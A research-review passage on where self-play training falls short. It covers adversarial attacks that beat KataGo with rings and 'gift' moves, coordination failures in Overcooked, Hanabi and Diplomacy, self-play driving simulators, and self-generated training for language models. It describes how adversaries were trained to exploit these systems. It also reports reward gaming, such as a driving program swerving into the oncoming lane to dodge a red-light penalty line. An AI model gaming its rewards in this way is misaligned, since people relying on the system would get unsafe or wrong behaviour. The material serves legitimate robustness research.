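In one game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making such offers. At move 344, the same kind of offer let the adversary save a large group. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

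KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and one of the network's inputs marks moves the rule forbids. But White's recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the stones, so the network has to predict this restriction when it evaluates the gift.

Wu concluded that the network had overgeneralized. The shape in the gift attack is fairly common in real games, but the moves leading to it usually come in a different order and the repetition rule makes no difference. In the dangerous positions, the network's predictions didn't change when Wu changed the repetition rule. Older KataGo networks misjudged these positions too.

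To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the shape appears in one training position in a hundred, and the repetition rule matters in one of every 10,000 of those. A network that ignores the rule will be right about the shape 99.99% of the time. Its mistakes will affect only one training position in a million, so training will do little to correct them.

Large rings are rare in self-play, while the gift shape is common but nearly all the examples of it are misleading. A pattern's frequency in training is therefore not enough to show that training covers it. The data also need to include enough cases where the usual response to the pattern is wrong, and it is hard to know which cases those are until someone finds them.

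The gift attack was easier to repair than the ring attack. The damage appears two or three moves after the gift, so a longer search will usually reveal it. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry out the attack when KataGo used a single visit per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

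### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions depend on people noticing what is missing. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by training KataGo and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

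After nine rounds, the final KataGo network could beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a low single-digit percentage of these games at 256 visits per move. That is still a poor result against opponents that otherwise play so weakly.

The researchers then trained the adversary once more, and it beat the final network in 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The adversary's training, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as the network's. It had practised only against networks using up to 512 visits, but what it learned still worked against networks that searched far more.

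The adversaries in the series all captured rings and differed mainly in details such as the size and position of the group inside. One built a very large inner group, some used ko fights, and the last used a small diamond of stones. These differences barely affect how hard the attack is for a human to stop, but the network had to learn a defence again each time.

A real attacker might not have access to the earlier networks, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final network. Both rediscovered the ring attack. One started from the same early adversary that had led to the gift attack. It learned to leave many of its own stones where the network could capture them immediately, while leading the network to build a ring with small gaps. When the adversary threatened to cut the ring at a gap, the network filled the gap instead of capturing one of the exposed stones,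 and lost the whole ring on the next move.

This adversary won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits, and training it took only 5% as much computation as training the network. It won 13% of games without any search, so its wins didn't come simply from searching more than its opponent. But when the network used 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. The other new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

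More varied opponents evidently helped, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary self-play is too narrow. But the test was limited because the nine adversaries all descended from the same one and all used rings, so the network trained against many versions of one trick and few other styles. Methods that train a whole population of players, such as policy-space response oracles, might do better. Tseng and colleagues recommend these methods but didn't try them.

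The extra training also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the researchers rated it 107 Elo points below the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them. The retrained network was still clearly superhuman. Training with a smaller share of games against the adversary might have preserved more of its strength, but the researchers were willing to accept the drop because their priority was a network that was hard to exploit.

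### A network without convolutions

If local processing caused the flaw, a network that can compare distant points directly should avoid it. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and at every layer each patch can receive information from any other. Tseng and colleagues trained one using a method close to KataGo's. It learned only from self-play, so it couldn't pick up the flaw by imitating a convolutional program.

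The transformer needed much more search than KataGo to play at the same level. The researchers estimated its rating at 3,974 Elo with 65,536 visits, slightly above the highest human rating on record at the time, 3,877. For games against people, they used a faster configuration with an estimated rating of 3,848. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original ring adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits, and Tseng and colleagues report that this was the easiest of his attacks.

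In a particularly clear example, the researchers set up a position on an 11-by-11 board that contained a ring and that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they broke the ring by swapping a single stone, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly putting Black ahead. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also got the original position right, giving White only 6.5%.

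This is strong evidence that the ring itself confuses the transformer, because a network that had trouble with large groups or crowded boards in general should have struggled with both positions. The board is also unlikely to have been too big for the transformer to process as a whole, since an 11-by-11 board has only 121 points.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, although they say a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. I would say instead that convolutions can't be the only cause but may make the problem worse. As a control, the researchers trained a convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength. They also cite another group's test, in which a network that combined convolutions with a transformer did better than a purely convolutional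 network on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

The original adversary did better against both networks as self-play made them stronger, so more of the same training wouldn't fix the flaw. Tseng and colleagues describe something similar in human players. Some beginners hurry to capture stones that can't escape, which wastes moves but stops an opponent from using those stones later. Once they learn that the captures are unnecessary, they lose this accidental protection. A strong Go program may leave the stones inside a ring alone because it has also learned that capturing them is unnecessary.

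The transformer's one loss to a professional also points to self-play. *Vision transformer*, the project's collection of its games, shows that Ryan Li chose the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner opening. The transformer played it badly and never caught up. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added positions from the opening to its training. The transformer trained without those positions. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the transformer won by 4 points.

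Two programs with different kinds of network thus developed the same two weaknesses after similar self-play. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play, so its training already relies on people to find and fill gaps. Adding positions seems to work better for the flying dagger than for rings, perhaps because that opening always starts with the same few moves, while an opponent can build a ring in many ways almost anywhere on the board.

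### What the repairs leave unexplained

The results fit Wu's account of rare and varied rings well. Practice with one kind of ring protected KataGo against that kind but much less against others. Narrow self-play explains why KataGo lacked this practice at first, but neither it nor Wu's account explains why the networks generalized so poorly once they had plenty. KataGo needed new examples for each version of the ring attack, whereas a novice can defend against all of them after hearing one explanation.

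That leaves deep learning itself as a possible cause, but these experiments can't separate its effects from those of self-play, because every program tested was a deep network trained by self-play. A useful test would be to train a strong network on a much wider range of games and see whether it still misjudged new kinds of ring. If it did, the problem would be mainly how networks learn from examples, and if not, mainly which examples self-play supplies.

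In either case, premise 3 is false as a general claim about these programs. They must generalize extremely well to new positions of the kinds that strong play produces, because they beat professionals, but they don't reliably generalize from ordinary groups to rings, or even from one ring to another. Premises 2 and 3 therefore both fail on large rings.

### Reasons for optimism

Defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took the equivalent of 282 days on a single graphics processor, while training the adversary took 5,114 days, about 18 times as long. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks would help the defender,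 as would a training method that learns a general defence from a few examples.

The repairs also made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, and no adversary has matched that against any of the repaired networks. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 processor-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the original, but most of that training was inherited from earlier adversaries. The final stage took only 293 processor-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat. An attacker who can build on published attacks may therefore need very little additional computation.

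More search helped against every adversary, and against some it was nearly a complete defence. However, the best adversaries did better against extra search than a normal opponent would. A repaired network needed more visits to beat them than to beat a copy of itself using 512 visits.

The last adversary in the series won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the two new adversaries' win rates of 4% and 5% at the same setting don't show that nine rounds of training had nearly solved the problem for a program that searches enough. A good attack existed, and the new adversaries had failed to find it. Their progress had stalled, but that doesn't prove much either, because the original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

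Results on small boards are more reassuring. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of about 11-by-11 or larger, and one of the adversaries needed 15-by-15. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, in the sense that KataGo can list most of the best opening lines. When a game is small enough for self-play to explore most of what an opponent could do, the coverage argument may be right. Tseng and colleagues did not focus on such boards because they don't expect AI systems to perform nearly perfectly in complicated real tasks.

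The network under attack also never changed during the experiments, which gave the attacker an advantage that a real one might not have. Developers who notice a new attack can retrain their program, as Wu did in February 2024, and the attacker then has to start looking again. Retraining limits how long an attack stays useful, but it doesn't help whoever loses the first games, and it requires someone to notice why the program lost.

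### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's public training run has continued on computing power donated by volunteers. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack because their software couldn't run it without extra work. The project's 2025 news mainly concerns new software versions and additional networks, including one for very large boards.

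KataGo has since added experimental support for training transformers, according to the notes for version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, but the program that plays the games could not yet use them. A later release reportedly let the program use them and described transformers as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. That would be a marked change from the 2024 experiment, in which the transformer was slower to train and weaker than a convolutional network.

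Nobody appears to have published a test of these transformers, or of any KataGo network newer than May 2024, against an adversary trained to beat it. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 weren't such a test, since he reportedly won by ordinary play. The newer networks have trained more on rings than any that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and may be harder to beat. But the 2024 transformer had the same flaw as KataGo, so changing the network is, by itself, a weak reason to expect the flaw to be gone.

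## Self-play in games with partners and in traffic

An attack on a Go program requires an opponent who wants the program to lose. Most people a system meets in real work don't want it to fail. A colleague wants the job done, and another driver wants to avoid a collision. Yet self-play often does worse with these people than with adversaries. When interests partly coincide, self-play loses the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games, and a program can fail even with a partner who is doing everything possible to help.

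This is a problem for premise 4 of the coverage argument, that real tasks allow the same kind of self-generation as games. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, whereas traffic involves many participants whose interests only partly conflict.

### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road with no markings, in a country neither of them knows. Each can keep left, keep right, or pull over and wait. Both get a payoff of 1 if they pass smoothly, 0 if they block each other, and 0.7 if either pulls over, because waiting takes time.

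| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right | Other pulls over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pull over | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. But a driver who learned to keep left and a driver who learned to keep right together get 0, even though each learned an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it wouldn't matter which equilibrium each had learned, because every equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against any opponent.

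Self-play will probably settle on whichever side the initial random weights favoured. The program then scores 1 in every training game, so further training has no errors to correct. If half of all training runs settle on each side, pairs of programs from separate runs will average 0.5. They would score higher by pulling over, but they don't learn this in self-play because pulling over scores lower when the other driver is a copy.

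Suppose a share p of local drivers keep right and the rest keep left. Keeping right earns p on average, so it beats pulling over once p is above 0.7. A driver could learn whether p is above 0.7 from a few minutes of watching traffic, but not from a billion kilometres of self-play. A small amount of human data can therefore help a great deal in a cooperative task.

Adding a third player can cause the same trouble even if one player's gain is always another's loss. Two players can then gain by making the third lose, but only if they agree on how to do it.

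*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests why unfamiliar players harm a program's results less in competition than in cooperation. A program that plans for its opponent's best reply gains if the opponent blunders. In the paper's small competitive example, a human mistake raises the program's score from an expected 3 points to 7, while in the cooperative version it lowers the score from an expected 8 to 1. The argument about competition assumes that the program correctly evaluates the position after the mistake, which KataGo fails to do with rings.

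### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested their idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, repeating this as many times as they can before the game ends. Most of the five kitchens used in the test make it hard to cooperate. In one, the cooks have to walk around a ring-shaped corridor without getting in each other's way.

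Some programs trained by self-play and others in a population of programs. A third kind began with self-play and gradually switched to practising with a network that imitated human players. To train this network, the researchers recorded about 16 games between humans in each kitchen and used half of the recordings. A second network, trained the same way on the other half, took the place of a human partner in the tests.

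The self-play programs did very well with their own copies, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match even the plain imitator. The program that had practised with the imitator did much better. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with a single type of program. The program trained with the imitator outscored both other types in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the stand-in. The researchers guess that the advantage shrank because people learned the self-play programs' habits and worked around them.

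Some of these habits were rigid. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs usually relied on both cooks circulating in one direction, and they kept colliding with a human coming the other way until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there while their human partner filled the bottom one.

Another possible explanation for the results is that an imitator behaves more erratically than a program trained for the reward, so practising with it produces more varied situations, which may help whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population training should also add variety and hadn't helped. But they suggested that self-play might become viable if one program had to learn many kitchens, because arbitrary habits that suit one kitchen would fail in others.

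Later work suggests that training with the right kind of varied partners helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains a program with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method that beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, although the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045). The convention that pure self-play finds worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

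*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. It reports that its method scored higher than earlier ones when paired with separately trained programs and with programs that imitate people. It also claims that the method cooperates better with humans, based on a study in which 73 people played with six methods in two kitchens.

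A varied pool of training partners can still lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Programs that train for the reward all make onion soup, so even the programs in a varied pool differ only in how they make it. A program trained with that pool then ruins the soup when its partner is a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes.

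### Private codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints, each of which may only point out cards of one colour or number. Partners can agree to give a hint any extra meaning, and self-play is very good at inventing such codes.

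In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point, then paired programs trained by the same method.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with another program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
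| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one of the worst pairs, a program hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play the second card. Each program's signals worked almost perfectly when it played with a copy of itself.

Other-play makes codes like these useless during training. The rules of Hanabi treat all the colours alike, so renaming them leaves the game unchanged. Each copy therefore sees the colours under its own random renaming, and a code that depends on a particular colour fails because the partner may see a different one. In symbols, other-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximizes

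$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\varphi(\pi^2)\big)\right],$$

where J is the pair's average score, π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random renaming. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²) instead.

On the unmarked road, other-play would randomly swap left and right for one of the drivers. Keeping to either side would earn 0.5 on average and pulling over would earn 0.7, so the program would learn to pull over. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on a game that also has two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

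The extra task trains the network to predict whether each of its cards is playable, which encourages it to rely on what the hints literally reveal. This task alone helped more than other-play did, so part of the problem can be solved without reasoning about symmetry.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with a program that used both methods and one with an earlier self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. On matched decks, the first program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in 3. The two programs were trained in different set-ups, so other-play may not explain the whole difference.

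The earlier program had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point. Programs trained with the same method can thus agree with each other and still be hard for people to work with. Other-play also needs designers to specify the symmetries, and it can't remove codes that don't depend on them. For example, one program trained with it used a hint about any colour to mean "play the fifth card".

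### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, possibly another player's, and the support works only if it exactly matches the attack. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

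*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, scoring 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. But a program trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, much as the Go adversaries beat KataGo.

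In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another. A program as good as the other six would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, in the table, is an earlier program built from human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
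| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did very badly among six copies of DORA, so DORA is far from weak. But each program did badly among players with other habits, including players produced by the same method in a separate run. The researchers conclude that self-play had found several incompatible equilibria, of which human play is only one.

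Starting from human data helped a great deal, but programs tend to drift away from human play as self-play continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with a permanent penalty. Each player i maximizes

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\tau_i),$$

where uᵢ is the player's usual payoff, τᵢ imitates human play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Stratego programs used a similar penalty to stop self-play from cycling. Here it also selects an equilibrium close to the one people use. The resulting program, Diplodocus, trained among players with different values of λ but chose its own moves with a small one. It therefore expected others to play roughly like people, while remaining free to play better than they did.

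The test was a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is probably too large to be due to chance. DORA performed close to average, far below its superhuman level in the two-player game.

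### Learning to drive among copies

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

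One network controls every moving participant, up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at a time. Each participant gets its own random weights on reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in its lane, obeying signals and moving smoothly. A driver with little weight on red lights will tend to run them, and a rare few drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the participant it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers with unknown priorities.

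The simulator also varies the roads by randomly stretching, skewing and mirroring eight maps with a total of 136 km of lanes. It adds noise to what drivers observe and how their vehicles move. Training discards up to 80% of the data, mainly from uneventful driving that the network already predicts well. Discarding this data gives unusual situations more weight in an average that ordinary ones would otherwise dominate, but it can't add situations that the simulated drivers never get into.

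Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the program on three benchmarks without further training, and it outscored the best specialized program on each.

| Benchmark | What the program has to do | What controls the other cars |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Drive 1 to 3 km through designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road | Hand-written rules |
| nuPlan | Drive for 8 to 14 seconds in a scene based on recorded traffic | A standard driving formula that follows the lane |
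| Waymax | Drive for 8 to 14 seconds in a scene based on recorded traffic | A similar formula that follows the path a human took |

The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan does not penalize it, so it is impressive that one program did well on all the benchmarks. In Waymax the program had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the program's fault. This was their own judgement, but they published videos of the incidents.

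The paper describes the tests on recorded traffic as driving among human drivers, which is an overstatement. The roads and starting positions are real, and so are the other cars' paths in Waymax, but a formula controls how those cars move along their paths. CARLA is also less new to the program than it may appear, because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own.

The paper reports an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and up to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But Gigaflow's figure comes from traffic made up of the program's own copies, so it doesn't measure how often the program would crash among people. It is equivalent to the Hanabi programs' score of 23.97 when playing with themselves.

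The program has also never had to find the other cars with sensors, because the simulator supplies their positions, sizes and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors could provide this kind of information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to programs that learn from images, but it also trains them in a simulator.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

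In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run the program in a real car. Their two networks scored 30 and 29 on the standard CARLA test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on at most 630 years of driving, never on CARLA's maps. Avoiding collisions transferred better than obeying traffic rules. The better network collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it violated traffic rules far more often.

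The researchers hadn't penalized the program for driving through stop signs, because their map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. It learned to stop mainly when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the violations they reviewed, it had nobody to yield to. In another 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane and penalized a car only for touching it. The program sometimes steered into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because their rule differed from CARLA's for cars that had already passed the line when the light changed.

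The program also got into deadlocks similar to the collisions in Overcooked. It would pull out to pass a stopped or slower vehicle while another car approached, both would brake, and neither would do anything more. If both drivers were human, one would normally reverse or make room.

### How much human driving a program needs

*SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play programs on real roads. Its method rewards the program for resembling a model of human driving, much as Diplodocus stays close to human play. *TerraZero* (2026), however, argues that imitation penalties keep self-play from exploring beyond recorded behaviour.

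*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures the effects of human data and of more varied roads. The figures here come from tests in which a driving formula controlled the other cars.

| Training maps | Human driving data | Tests with a collision that was the program's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |
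| 1,000 | None | 5.8% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% |

Half an hour of human driving data helped a lot, and three hours helped less, which is odd if the benefit comes from knowing human habits well. Using ten times as many maps helped much more than either amount of human data. But the cars in this test were controlled by a formula and had few human habits to accommodate, so the test probably underestimates how much the human data helps.

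### Why driving looks easier than Hanabi

People settled most driving conventions long ago and wrote them down. Gigaflow's program didn't have to develop its own convention for which side of the road to use, because its reward favoured following the lanes on the map. The reward also penalized running red lights. In Hanabi, the rules specify only that a red hint identifies the red cards, and leave any further meaning to the players.

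Physical constraints also help. Braking for an obstacle makes sense whatever other drivers believe, and a program can learn this from copies of itself. The Tartu results fit this explanation well, since collision avoidance transferred to CARLA but obedience to unrewarded or badly specified rules did not.

The variety that designers added also matters. Sisask and colleagues varied each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% without telling the program, and without this variation their programs made no meaningful progress in CARLA. Gigaflow's hidden aims probably discourage private codes in the same way that renaming colours does in Hanabi. But designers can only vary what they think of.

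These advantages are real, but much of the remaining difference may come from how the programs were tested. The Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy programs had trouble with real people or with programs that had learned different habits. Gigaflow's program has faced only its own copies and fairly simple programs, often for a few seconds at a time. Its results are good evidence that self-play can teach a program to avoid collisions and follow written rules. They provide little evidence about how it would handle a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, where two drivers have to work out who will reverse.

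Premise 4 therefore holds for the parts of driving that designers can build into a simulator, which may be most of them. When the right move depends on an unwritten convention, self-play can prepare a program for many possible conventions, but the program needs data from people to learn which one they use.

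## Self-generated tasks for mathematics, code and language models

Mathematics and programming have far fewer unwritten conventions than traffic. A proof is valid whoever reads it, and anyone can run a program to see what it does. These fields should therefore fit premise 4, that real tasks allow the same kind of self-generation as games. But they usually have no opponent whose moves create new situations, and no final score. So a system that practises on its own data needs a proposer to make up the problems and a verifier to check the answers.

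The verifier and the proposer can fail independently. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the system learns mistakes. If the proposer keeps to a narrow range of problems, the system may be unprepared for the problems people bring to it, even if every checked answer is right. For example, the rules of Go gave KataGo an excellent verifier, but rings of stones rarely came up in its self-play games.

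### Puzzles made from programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to invent programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
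| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | The program | Runs it on examples the solver hasn't seen |

For example, a program might double a number and add 1. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input 3 and must find the output, 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output 7 and must find the input, 3. In an induction task, it sees that 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 11 and must write the program.

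For deduction and abduction, a round of training goes as follows.

1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new one that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the new program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages, or gives different outputs when run twice.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
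5. Training updates the model on both roles, and valid puzzles join the store of examples.

In the second step, Python computes the correct answer, so the model can learn from a puzzle it sets but cannot yet solve. The check is not quite perfect, because a program that returns heads or tails at random gives the same output twice half the time and would then pass. Otherwise, running the code is about as reliable as applying the rules of a game.

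If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing when s is 0.

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 75% | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

If the solver makes eight attempts at each puzzle, the proposer's expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success. Almost impossible puzzles earn less on average because the solver will usually fail every attempt, just as it would on an impossible puzzle, and the proposer then earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸.

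Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialized in programming. Its average on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Three models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, averaging from 41.6 to 45.8. Larger models gained more, but Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-made problems.

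The "zero" in the title refers to the problems and answers used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. The result is evidence that practice on self-generated problems can build on what a model has learned from people, which is a weaker claim than AlphaZero's results support.

The proposer's reward also accounted for only a small part of the gain. In a version built on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, full training raised the average by 7.0 points, and training only the solver raised it by 5.6. Withholding the earlier puzzles from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the average by 3.0 points, perhaps because the puzzles became less varied.

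### When a model marks its own answers

Most mathematics questions in ordinary language don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the label.

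Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right by comparing them with stronger models' answers. The table shows the results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 42.6 in mathematics before training.

| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
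| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges saw different samples of questions and could be wrong, but both found a steep decline. The questions were getting harder, as intended. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third's. The system also keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree, which removes the easy questions, where the vote is most reliable. If four answers are 12, three are 15 and the rest are scattered, the label is 12. If the right answer is 15, training rewards the wrong answer, much as self-play could not correct KataGo when both sides misjudged a position in the same way.

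It is surprising, then, that the solver improved at all. In the paper's main results, it averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, compared with 50.6 for the same model trained on human-labelled problems. The use of Qwen models may partly explain the improvement. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that reinforcement learning can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards are random, while other model families benefit little. R-Zero raised the scores of two models derived from Llama by only 2 to 3 points.

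Wrong labels don't fully explain the later decline either. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have got worse because they were trained on their own output. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline in label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

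### Training on a model's own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 concerns an obscure subject, and each new model learns from 10,000 sentences by its predecessor. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the subject is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A model that never encounters the subject will not write about it, so no later model can learn about it from its predecessor.

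Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Later models lost the rarer content and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that nobody needs to throw the old data away. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new output to everything collected so far. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, the error after n generations, as a multiple of the first model's error, is

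$$n \ \text{ if the data are replaced}, \qquad 1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2} \ \text{ if they accumulate}.$$

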